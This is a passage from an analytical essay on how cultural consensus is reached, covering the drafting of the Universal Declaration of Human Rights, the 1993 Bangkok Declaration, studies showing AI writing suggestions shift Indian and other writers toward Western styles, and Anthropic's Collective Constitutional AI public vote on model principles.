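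Their absence probably affected the text. The General Assembly's Third Committee, which reviewed the draft in late 1948, adopted a separate article on the rights of people in colonies and other territories without self-government. A sub-committee then turned it into a paragraph of Article 2. According to the United Nations (1948) record of the debate, Yugoslavia's delegate protested that the original had been perfectly clear and the new text was too vague. Drucker and Odinkalu find that Article 2 only hints at colonialism. Yugoslavia may have welcomed the chance to embarrass the colonial powers, but nobody from the colonies was there to object.

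### UNESCO's survey of intellectuals

During the drafting of the Declaration, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked intellectuals around the world for their views on human rights. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* reconstructs this survey from the archives. UNESCO published 30 replies in 1949, and Goodale found 22 more and some refusals. Those who wrote back included Gandhi, the poet T. S. Eliot and the composer Arnold Schoenberg. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Many on the left saw human rights as an eighteenth-century idea that suited capitalism.

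Decades later, some scholars cited the survey as proof that every culture already contained the principles of human rights. Goodale considers this implausible, and fifty-two replies from people who chose to answer can't establish what the world's cultures contain. At most, they can show that thoughtful people reached similar conclusions from different starting points, although a consensus may not need more than that.

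### How the wording of Article 1 changed

Article 1 begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." It then describes people as having "reason and conscience" and calls on them to treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". *Charles Malik, His Idea of 'Reason'* (Pallares-Yabur, 2022) traces the wording through the UN's records, and Columbia University's *Article 1* covers the last changes.

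| Stage | Change | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1947 | Men are "members of one family" and shall regard each other as brothers | Cassin |
| 16 June 1947 | Adds "endowed with reason" | Probably Malik |
| 17 June 1947 | Proposal that leads to the addition of "conscience" | Chang |
| December 1947 | Adds "born" and "by nature" | Cassin and Carlos Romulo of the Philippines |
| Autumn 1948 | Removes "by nature" | Belgium, with Chang's support |
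| Final stages | Replaces "all men" with "all human beings" | The UN's Commission on the Status of Women, among others |

Chang had asked to include the Confucian idea of *ren*, which he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness" and which means something like sympathy for other people and awareness of them. He suggested "sympathy" or "conscience" in English and said he would accept "conscience" unless he found a better word, and "conscience" stayed in the text.

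Malik believed in natural law, the doctrine that people can find moral rules by reasoning about human nature. The phrase "by nature" suited him, but Chang wanted it removed to avoid a theological argument, and only four delegates voted to keep it. Malik was sorry to lose it, but in January 1949 he told a Canadian audience that "endowed" already meant "endowed by nature", so there was still ample room to read natural law into the Declaration.

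Both men could therefore accept the sentence for their own reasons, but it conveyed Malik's idea better than Chang's. English readers can easily find Malik's idea in "endowed with reason", but few would find *ren* in "conscience", which usually means a private sense of right and wrong, while *ren* concerns a relation between people. Lucas Tse, in the University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights*, also observes that the translation diverged from Chang's concept. This is assimilation on a small scale. A count of successful proposals would record it as a Confucian success, even though the Confucian idea had mostly disappeared from the text.

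### The vote and the abstentions

The Third Committee spent more than eighty meetings on the draft and considered 168 amendments. In the final vote, 48 states were in favour and none against. Saudi Arabia, South Africa and six communist states abstained, and another two states did not take part.

A state's abstention doesn't necessarily mean that the text was unfair to it. South Africa's government was building apartheid, and any wording it could willingly support would have failed most South Africans. Saudi Arabia is a harder case because its disagreements were partly religious, but other Muslim delegates took different positions on the same questions. On the day of the vote, Egypt's delegate expressed reservations about the right to change one's religion and defended religious limits on marriage, which he distinguished from bans based on race or colour (United Nations, 1948). Pakistan's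 delegate cited the Koran on freedom of conscience and, according to another United Nations record, said that Islam sought converts and recognised other religions' right to do the same.

Saudi Arabia and Pakistan also disagreed about child marriage. Pakistan's delegate insisted that people could marry only at "full age", and blocked a change to "legal marriageable age", which would have let each country's law decide. The Peking University framework has one agent negotiate for the whole "African-Islamic" region, so it could not have included this argument.

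### The anthropologists' objection

Herskovits, an American anthropologist, sent UNESCO a critical statement, then revised it for the Commission on Human Rights. It appeared as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). He asked how a declaration could apply to everyone without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America.

Herskovits's argument had three steps. First, people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. Second, science has no technique for ranking cultures by quality. Third, standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that generalises one culture's moral code will apply less well to the rest of humanity. He also had in mind that Western powers had treated other ways of life as inferior, and had used this supposed inferiority to justify ruling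 and exploiting people.

The historical point is strong, but the philosophical argument has a gap. Even if nobody can rank cultures, it doesn't follow that everyone ought to respect them. That duty is itself a universal standard, and Herskovits said such standards could not be drawn from one culture's beliefs. He also wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom", which leaves little freedom for a person who disagrees with her society. Where a government oppressed its citizens, he hoped that people's underlying cultural values would restrain it. This was optimistic so soon after the Second World War, and it doesn't help where those values support the oppression. His position would protect a minority culture from a dominant one, but not a minority within that minority culture.

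The American Anthropological Association has since changed its conclusion but kept part of its criticism. In 1999, its members voted for a declaration that committed anthropologists to defending human rights. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* describes human rights as inherent in human existence, but calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound". It adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of these rights on another.

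### How much non-Western delegates influenced the text

*How human rights went global*, an openDemocracy article by the political scientist Susan Waltz, describes how delegates from many regions, not only the West, shaped the Declaration. Delegates from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark fought for the wording "all human beings", a change Eleanor Roosevelt thought unnecessary. Egypt's delegate supplied the preamble's passage extending the rights to people in territories under the members' rule. Latin American delegates worked with others to include food, clothing, housing and medical care. The delegate from the Philippines argued successfully against a suggestion to make allowances for cultural practices in the article on torture.

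This is good evidence against the claim that Western governments simply wrote down their own values. In several cases, non-Western delegates wanted the text to be more universal than their Western colleagues did. It is weaker evidence that the delegates represented whole value systems. Chang had studied with the American philosopher John Dewey, and Malik had a doctorate from Harvard and drew heavily on Aquinas. The delegates also spoke for governments, and a Chinese farmer or a Lebanese villager might have disagreed with both men about what people owe one another.

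Later support helps the case for consensus. In 1966, a much larger UN unanimously approved two treaties based on the Declaration, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The former colonies accepted most of what earlier members had written, but they also added the right of peoples to self-determination, which is not in the Declaration, as the first article of both treaties.

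### Agreement on norms without agreement on reasons

Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus explains how people with incompatible beliefs could sincerely endorse one text. Each party supports the shared principles for reasons found in its own doctrine, and the parties need to agree only on principles for a limited subject, such as how governments may treat people. A Christian might oppose torture because God made people in his image, and an atheist because it causes terrible suffering. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. A group in an overlapping consensus would keep supporting the principles even if it became more powerful, because its own beliefs support them.

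In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) applied this idea to relations between civilisations. He called for an "unforced consensus" in which groups agree on norms of conduct, disagree about why they are right, and are content to live with the disagreement. Taylor quotes the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's volume. Maritain was certain that only his own justification of human rights was sound, but he could still agree on practical matters with people who were equally certain of theirs.

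Taylor also questions whether the shared norms need to take the form of rights. Saying "I have a right to life" instead of "it is wrong to kill me" gives me a kind of property, which I have a role in enforcing and can in principle waive. Taylor traces the central place of this legal form to European history, and separates it from the Western philosophy that emphasizes the individual and consent. Another society might adopt the legal form without the philosophy, or express similar ideas about people through different laws. He suspects that both the legal form and the philosophy would need some changes.

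According to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), Taylor gave the example of Buddhism, whose reverence for life he thought could support norms much like those of Western human rights, despite a very different outlook. On gender equality, where some traditions offer less support, he advised campaigners not to present change as a radical break with the past, since this could provoke a fundamentalist reaction. That may be good tactics, but women would have to wait for equality until others found their own reasons to accept it.

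The political scientist Donald Emmerson raised another difficulty at the same workshop. Taylor's proposal assumes that people can debate freely, which they can't do in an authoritarian state. A government might report that its people agree for reasons of their own when it hasn't allowed them to disagree.

### Whether a minority keeps its own reasons

Leaving reasons out of a text protects a minority from having to endorse reasons it doesn't share. If Article 1 had based human rights on natural law, a Confucian or an atheist could have signed only by accepting a foreign doctrine or pretending to accept one.

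The protection weakens when people have to apply the norm to a new case. Suppose two communities accept a right to life, but one believes life belongs to God and the other believes it belongs to the person living it. If a dying patient asks a doctor to end her life, the second community can treat her request as waiving the right. The first can't, because in its view the right was never hers to give up. The agreed words don't settle the matter, so judges or officials will have to supply a reason, and if most of them come from the second community, its reason will usually prevail. The first community still has its beliefs, but they no longer affect how the shared rule works.

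The Declaration may also give reasons for the rights it lists. *Repensar la universalidad y neutralidad de Peng Chun Chang* argues that the drafters included a philosophical foundation, so the text need not be read as a Rawlsian overlapping consensus. Article 1 supports this to some extent. It describes people as "endowed with reason and conscience", and it is hard to see why the drafters would include that description except to explain why people have rights.

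### Whether the shared part shrinks

Émile Saint-Lot of Haiti, who presented the text to the General Assembly, called it "a kind of common denominator". A true common denominator should be short, because each new party can shrink the set of items that everyone accepts but can't add to it. A party whose support the others need will also find it easier to get an item removed. On this view, an overlapping consensus could easily end up as a list of what powerful states were already willing to accept.

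The Declaration is longer than a list of shared values would be, because the drafters did more than look for overlap. Latin American states and others got social and economic rights, and the Soviet bloc got the repeated use of "everyone" and "no one" throughout the articles. This resembles a package deal, in which each side accepts things it cares less about to get the things it wants. A package can serve weaker parties better than an overlap does, since it can include items that the strongest would never have proposed.

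But agreeing to the package committed states to little. A state could accept a right to medical care in 1948 without having to provide any, and the binding treaties took another eighteen years. Claims did shrink when they threatened something the powerful valued, as happened with the separate article on colonies. France supported the Declaration and, as Tse notes, went on to use increasing violence in Algeria and Vietnam.

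### The Bangkok Declaration of 1993

Asian governments met in Bangkok in the spring of 1993 to prepare for a world conference on human rights. In the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), they reaffirmed their commitment to the Universal Declaration and agreed that no violation of human rights could be justified. They also complained that international human rights bodies dealt mainly with one category of rights, and they opposed making aid depend on a country's human rights record. They wrote that human rights were universal but should be considered with "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion in mind.

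Some of this complaint was fair. Poorer states had been promised economic rights as well, and saw richer states pressing mostly for civil and political rights. Indonesia's delegate asked how people could express opinions freely if they were illiterate.

Over a hundred non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from the region also came to Bangkok, and many of them disputed their governments' account of Asian values. In their own declaration, quoted in Walsh's *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (1993), they described universal standards as "rooted in many cultures" and rejected cultural practices that violate women's rights. Clarence Dias, a lawyer, warned that people promised bread now and freedom later might end up with neither. Walsh, who worked for an Australian aid council and sympathised with the NGOs, called the governments' text a manifesto for the rights of states. The governments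 weren't united. Japan, the largest aid donor, said it would consider human rights when giving aid.

The two sides in this dispute accepted the same norms on paper but disagreed about who could judge whether a government was complying. Very little of the dispute was about reasons in Taylor's sense, and the NGOs did not ask anyone to adopt a Western philosophy. A theory that separates norms from justifications doesn't help much here, because a government can endorse a norm for excellent reasons of its own and still refuse to let anyone check its compliance.

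The Asian governments were asking for protection from the dominant values of the West, but they held the dominant position at home. They stressed the rights of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities and of indigenous peoples. But they limited self-determination to peoples under colonial or foreign rule, and added that nobody should use it to undermine a state's territorial integrity. Because they also called for non-interference, a minority in an Asian state would have to take its complaint mainly to the government it was complaining about.

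The governments reached a compromise at the world conference in June. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), states should bear national and regional particularities in mind, but every state has a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic and cultural system. Each side could quote the half of the sentence that supported it, though the duty is in the second half. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue Modes of Human Rights Understanding* (1997), which commented on Taylor's proposal, ended with the question of who should take part in the dialogue. In Bangkok, governments and NGOs had both claimed to speak for Asia, and a consensus with one group would have differed greatly from a consensus with the other.

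### Human rights as a basis for aligning AI

Gabriel proposes human rights as a possible overlapping consensus for AI, mostly for the reasons that appealed to Taylor. People can support the same rights because they consider life sacred, because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, or because rights have reduced suffering. An AI system could respect those rights without taking a position on which reason is correct.

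He also sees a trade-off. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give an AI system little guidance beyond what to avoid. Rights to goods such as health care and education would give it fuller guidance, but fewer people agree on them. The most widely acceptable standard is therefore likely to give the least guidance. Article 16 of the Declaration, for example, rules out forced marriage by requiring the free and full consent of both people, but it doesn't settle how much weight a daughter should give her parents' wishes.

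Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, and an AI company is not a state. Freedom of expression limits a government's power to punish someone for a blasphemous joke, but it doesn't settle whether a model should write the joke on request. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue's view that human rights protect people against "standard threats", which can change. If AI creates new threats, people may need protections that nobody considered in 1948.

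Another approach is to look for agreement among the AI principles that organisations have already published. Gabriel discusses a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who analysed 84 such documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But private companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and most came from economically developed countries. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented. Latin American states were the largest bloc pressing for human rights in 1945, so in this respect the search for AI principles began with a narrower group than the Declaration did.

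The agreement was also partly a matter of wording. Two organisations can both endorse fairness when one means that a system should not be biased and the other means that poor people should share in the profits from AI. On Rawls's or Taylor's view, people can reach a consensus while differing over why fairness matters, but these organisations disagree about what it requires. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. A real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they had seen the principles in use.

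The skew in authorship doesn't prove that people elsewhere would reject the five principles. Kenyans and Peruvians may well want privacy and transparency too, and researchers could survey them to find out. But a survey about a finished list measures only whether people accept it. When former colonies helped write the treaties of 1966, they added self-determination, a priority that would have been hard to discover by asking them whether they approved of the Declaration.

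## Indian and American writers using the same AI writing assistant

If millions of people accept similar mid-sentence suggestions from an AI model, their writing could drift in one direction, as the simulated cultures did when they debated the American agent. This could happen even though nobody asks them to negotiate, vote or endorse a text on behalf of their culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested this by having Indians and Americans write short essays, some with suggestions from an AI model and some without.

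### The writing tasks

The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each had lived in only one country. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive AI suggestions, and the rest wrote unaided. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics concern visible parts of a culture. The researchers chose the email to bring out values that people rarely state.

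When a writer paused, GPT-4o proposed up to ten words in grey text. The writer could press a key to accept them or keep typing. The model's instructions included nothing about culture. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" made little difference. With or without it, the model began with Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the writer's own words gave an Indian context.

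### How similar the essays became

As in the Peking University framework, software turned each essay into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers paired every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic and calculated each pair's cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from an essay's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American.

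| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Average time per essay, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per essay, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The most striking result is for the emails, where the classifier did hardly better than a program that always answered "Indian". Such a program would be right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. An email about leave contains few dishes or festivals that show where the writer is from, which suggests that the phrasing changed. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, because a grammar checker found that errors decreased about equally in both groups. Still, 65 emails are very few for training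 a classifier.

Similarity scores alone can't show which group moved towards the other, so the researchers compared essays that one group wrote with suggestions to essays that the other wrote without them. Suggestions made Indian essays more similar to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays more similar to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The Indian writers may have moved further partly because they used the assistant more. The model's text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

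A shared assistant would make essays more alike even if it had no cultural leaning. If two people each copy half an essay from the same source, their essays will resemble each other wherever the source comes from. A third group, with suggestions from a model that favoured Indian examples, would have helped separate the effect of sharing an assistant from the effect of its cultural leaning. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they look.

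Another weakness of cosine similarity is that, with some embeddings, the score rises just because texts get longer. Liu and Shu (2026) demonstrated this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, using 6 million comments from the discussion site Reddit. When they replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of an apparent cultural effect remained. Length probably doesn't explain the results of the experiment with Indians and Americans, because the essays were of similar length in all four groups. Liu and Shu also found no serious risk in one-time comparisons that use this type of embedding.

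### Whether Americans benefited more

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the suggestions helped Americans more, but the evidence for this is weak. Writing time fell by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and the difference was not significant. Productivity, defined as words written per second, rose in both groups. Americans scored higher only after the researchers divided each writer's productivity by the number of suggestions the writer had accepted.

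That ratio divides writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, so it doesn't measure how much the suggestions helped. Suppose two people write 0.4 words per second, one after accepting two suggestions and the other after accepting four. The first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, even if the first would have been just as fast with no suggestions. The Indian writers accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw (25% against 19%), so they would tend to score lower whether or not they benefited less.

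The researchers suggest that Indians had to work harder than Americans to make the AI's suggestions fit. Indians modified a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, but this four-point gap is about the size of the statistical uncertainty in each figure.

### How Indian participants described their own customs

One unaided essay on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, describes worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with AI suggestions mentions lamps and fireworks, but also family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". One unaided writer prepares biryani, a spiced rice dish, in the style of the Malabar coast and serves it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while a writer with AI suggestions praises its "rich flavors and spices". The unaided essay on Onam, a harvest festival in the state of Kerala, explains how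 the festive meal in the north differs from that in the rest of the state, while the assisted one mentions traditional meals, flowers and cultural events.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the suggestions led people to describe their own culture from a Western perspective and make Indian food sound exotic. The loss of detail is easy to see in these examples. The exoticism is less clear, since the unaided biryani essay also calls nutmeg exotic. In the pair about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, the assisted essay actually includes more about prayers and offerings than the unaided one. Different people wrote the two essays in each pair, so these examples can illustrate a possible pattern but not show how common it is.

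The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, and none without them did. The share who chose Christmas hardly changed, at 3 of 24 without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them. The paper reports that the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but by its own list of names, 23 of the 36 people with suggestions chose one, which is a rise to 64%. The 44% seems to come from counting each name once, although five people chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president APJ Abdul Kalam.

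### From a default suggestion to future training data

The influence could build up in five steps.

1. A writer types "My favorite food is". The model knows nothing about her and suggests pizza or sushi. For festivals, its first suggestion was always Christmas.
2. She usually ignores it. Participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, and often dismissed the others within half a second.
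3. Once she has typed "biryani", the suggestions fit better. People accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of an essay and 15.9% in the last third. She keeps her topic but accepts a stock description of it.
4. Other people read the text and gradually adjust their idea of what normal writing looks like.
5. Some of the text goes online, where AI companies collect it to train new models, which then suggest the same phrases more often.

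The experiment recorded the first three steps, while the last two are predictions. The third step is probably more important than the first, though it gets less attention. An Indian writer can easily see that Christmas is the wrong festival, but has no obvious reason to reject a bland sentence about Diwali, because nothing in it is false.

### Later studies with newer models and larger samples

The experiment covered one session with a small group of people who do online tasks in English. The Indian participants were probably more familiar with American culture than most people in India, and 85% of them had a university degree. GPT-4o is now an old model. The experiment also measured style much more than values, and someone who accepts a blander description of Diwali may still care about Lakshmi as much as before. Participants answered a values questionnaire after writing, but the researchers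 used it only to confirm that the two national groups differed.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, used newer models and tested influence in both directions. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language. The employees wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect for the other. The researchers chose the most contrasting drafts from the output of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then counted signs of indirectness and deference, such as apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words.

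| | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

An AI draft can pull Americans towards a Japanese style as easily as it can pull Japanese writers towards an American one. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. This is partly because people kept more than 85% of the draft on average. Their emails ended up close to it, so those who started furthest away moved furthest.

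In ordinary use, the direction of the pressure depends on which draft a model offers by default. The three models wrote more indirectly when the researchers prompted them in Japanese (10.5 markers per 100 words) than in English (7.8). A Japanese employee who writes in Japanese would probably face less pressure than the experiment created, but an Indian who works in English doesn't have that protection. The analysis also excludes anyone who didn't request both drafts, 36% of the Americans and 3% of the Japanese.

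Studies of published writing cover more people over longer periods, but their evidence is less direct. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) examined 5.65 million scientific articles from 2021 to 2024 with authors in non-English-speaking countries. They identified likely AI-assisted articles by words that models overuse. By 2024, these articles had become 0.4% more similar to American articles, compared with other articles from the same countries, a shift of only about a tenth of the typical spread between articles. Even this small shift is uncertain, because they measured similarity with embeddings from a type of model that Liu and Shu consider unsuitable for this purpose and did not control for length.

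Some convergence may be towards the models' own style rather than any national style. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of authors' native languages, or L1s, in research abstracts. Differences between groups had already begun to narrow towards American English before language models came into use, so the models can't explain all of the change. British authors' style also shifted significantly. After the models arrived, European groups that had used many articles ("a" and "the") dropped sharply towards the lower rates previously typical of East Asian authors, so this change was not a move towards native English.

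Two studies found no homogenisation where it might be expected, although neither compared national cultures. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined entries to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike in its literal wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did. When Liu and Shu corrected for length, the apparent homogenisation after ChatGPT's release disappeared from the Reddit comments and from 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

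There is therefore good evidence that an assistant changes what people write while using it, but still little evidence that whole cultures are converging. Nobody in these experiments used an assistant for months and then wrote without it, which would be the best way to find out whether the change lasts.

### Whether fairly chosen principles would have prevented the shift

Even if Indians and Americans had agreed beforehand that the assistant must treat their cultures equally, it would still have had to suggest something after "My favorite food is", and pizza wouldn't have violated that agreement. In the actual experiment, nothing in the model's instructions favoured the West. The skew came from its predictions of which words were likely to come next, which a general agreement about values doesn't change.

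A more specific instruction can help somewhat. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models edit 1,490 texts, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. When instructed to make the text more professional, the models removed 71.5% of politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "Respected Sir", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. Instructing them to preserve regional expressions and cultural voice reduced the overall rate of erasure by 29%.

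Another option is to warn users. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated part of the Indian–American experiment with 149 people, again using GPT-4o. Some of them saw a chart of the AI's supposed values just before writing. The model's share of their essays was 24%, against 36% for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. But when people first answered the same values questions themselves, the chart had no significant effect on reliance, and their essays were more alike than those of people who saw no chart. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so the chart probably worked more as a general warning than as a guide to particular biases.

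The most useful rules might be about how the assistant is designed. It could make no suggestions until the writer has named a topic, or learn from samples of her own writing, as Agarwal and colleagues propose. A public vote on values would include these options only if someone put them on the ballot.

Adapting to the user's country is a cruder solution. An assistant that suggested Diwali to every Indian writer would be wrong for those who chose Christmas without AI help and for a writer from Kerala who celebrates Onam. It would replace American defaults with the defaults of India's largest groups.

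### When cultural change is a wrong

Cultures have always borrowed from one another, and their members often welcome the result. According to the biryani essay written without AI, the Mughals brought the dish to India, so the tradition that the AI suggestions flattened was an import. Sakai and colleagues accept that communication norms usually change as people interact. Some users also have good reasons to want the dominant style. Filimonovic and colleagues found the strongest convergence among teams from countries whose languages are most distant from English, and they think AI is lowering a barrier that has kept such researchers out of journals. They leave open whether this is real inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard. Denying those researchers AI help to preserve variety would put them at a disadvantage for the benefit of others.

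Agarwal and colleagues see the shift as a form of cultural imperialism, in which one culture dominates and suppresses the knowledge, practices and languages of others. They connect it to technology companies that pay workers in poorer countries very little to label data and then build products around Western norms. They also worry that writing affects thinking, so people who constantly receive suggestions from another culture may come to see their own as inferior, though their experiment didn't test this.

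The change isn't wrong just because it is one-sided. Most borrowing is uneven, and speakers of a small language who adopt hundreds of words from a large one haven't suffered an injustice if they wanted the words. The complaint is stronger when the people who change have no influence over the source. Indian users had no say in GPT-4o's defaults, and most couldn't have known what they were.

It is harder to tell whether the writers chose the result, because they were free to reject every suggestion and did reject most of them. But a writer can freely accept ten phrases, each to save a few seconds, without choosing the essay that results. One test would be to show a writer her unaided version beside the assisted one and ask which she would rather send. The change looks like ordinary borrowing if she prefers the assisted version for reasons of her own, but not if she hadn't noticed that Lakshmi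 had disappeared.

Even informed choices by individuals may not make the outcome fair. Suppose most researchers in a country sensibly decide to let AI make their papers sound American. Editors may then start to read the older style as careless, and the few who still prefer it will have to give it up or accept more rejections. Their options are worse because of what the others freely chose. A community that wanted to keep its style would have to decide on it together, which its members can't do with a key that accepts or rejects the next ten words.

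## Public input into the written principles of AI models

In 2023, Anthropic trained an AI model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in technology. Anthropic's employees had previously chosen the principles for its Claude models. The experiment is a good test of whether a vote can choose values fairly because Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) published the votes, the selection rule and both sets of principles in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

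### How participants proposed and voted on principles

The two organisations first had to decide whose votes to count. Anthropic's blog post, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists the alternatives they considered, such as advertising on social media or starting with associations like Black in AI, whose members could bring in others. They settled on 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company that recruited them couldn't also match them by race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. But the filter also excluded people who are affected by AI but don't follow news about it.

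Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, without discussing the statements with one another.

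The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible. This left 275, about a quarter of what people had written. Many of these decisions were easy, but some required judgement. The researchers rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because new principles can't give a model that ability.

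### Majority support and support in every group

A simple majority vote would have let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. To avoid this, the researchers used software that places people with similar voting patterns close together on a map and then divides the map into clusters. It found two opinion groups, A and B. Each statement got a score:

score = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

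The score runs from 0 to 1, and a "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree". Because the shares are multiplied, strong support in one group can't make up for very weak support in the other. In the following example, group A has 80 people and group B has 20.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be honest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| The AI should be friendly | 75% | 100% | 80% | 0.75 |
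| The AI should put individual liberty first | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| The AI should put the common good first | 20% | 95% | 35% | 0.19 |

If a statement needed 70% of all votes, the first three would pass. The experiment's cut-off was a score of 0.723, which only honesty and friendliness reach. Friendliness and individual liberty have the same overall support, but most of group B doesn't agree with putting liberty first.

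Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public. They matched the number to make training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. To make the cut-off, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. If everyone in one group agreed with a statement, it could still miss the cut-off if 28% of the other group did not.

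### What the selection rule left out

Two of the real statements that failed closely resemble the last two in the example. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers dropped both because the opinion groups disagreed about them.

Leaving out both principles favours whichever side the model already leans towards, even though it looks balanced. If a user asks whether she should take a job abroad or stay to look after her parents, the model will still give its default answer, which on such dilemmas is usually more individualist than the answers local people give in surveys.

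The researchers labelled eight of their own 21 statements as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, marginalised communities and democracy. Only one of the eight, a statement against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close match in the final list.

Another of the eight was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. It presumably didn't get enough support in at least one group, although Huang and colleagues don't discuss it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's list with the company's own. The company's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and the public's has none. On this point, a few employees gave people outside the West more protection than a representative sample of Americans did. That isn't very surprising,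 because hardly any of the people such a principle would protect had a vote.

The rule also protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose group B has 200 people, and 20 of them belong to a small religious community. If those 20 all oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, support is 100% in group A and 90% in group B, so the score is 0.90 and the statement passes easily. The proportional veto suggested for the Habermas Machine would give those 20 people some blocking power, even if the software had not identified them as a group.

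Adding more groups would also make it harder for statements to pass. If 95% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.90 with two groups, but 0.60 with ten, and fails. A worldwide vote with one group for each major culture would therefore keep only the least controversial statements, unless the organisers lowered the cut-off. A lower cut-off would be harder to interpret, because a score of 0.5 with ten groups could mean 93% support in every group, or unanimous support in nine and an even split in the tenth.

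### How the publicly chosen principles changed the model

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's standard constitution. Merging discarded information about how often people had raised an idea. For example, ten statements about objectivity became four principles, which had no more weight than any others. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would, in one sense, have preserved majority opinion better.

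In constitutional training, a model writes two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. The model learns from many such choices to write the preferred kind of response. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any differences between the models should come from the principles.

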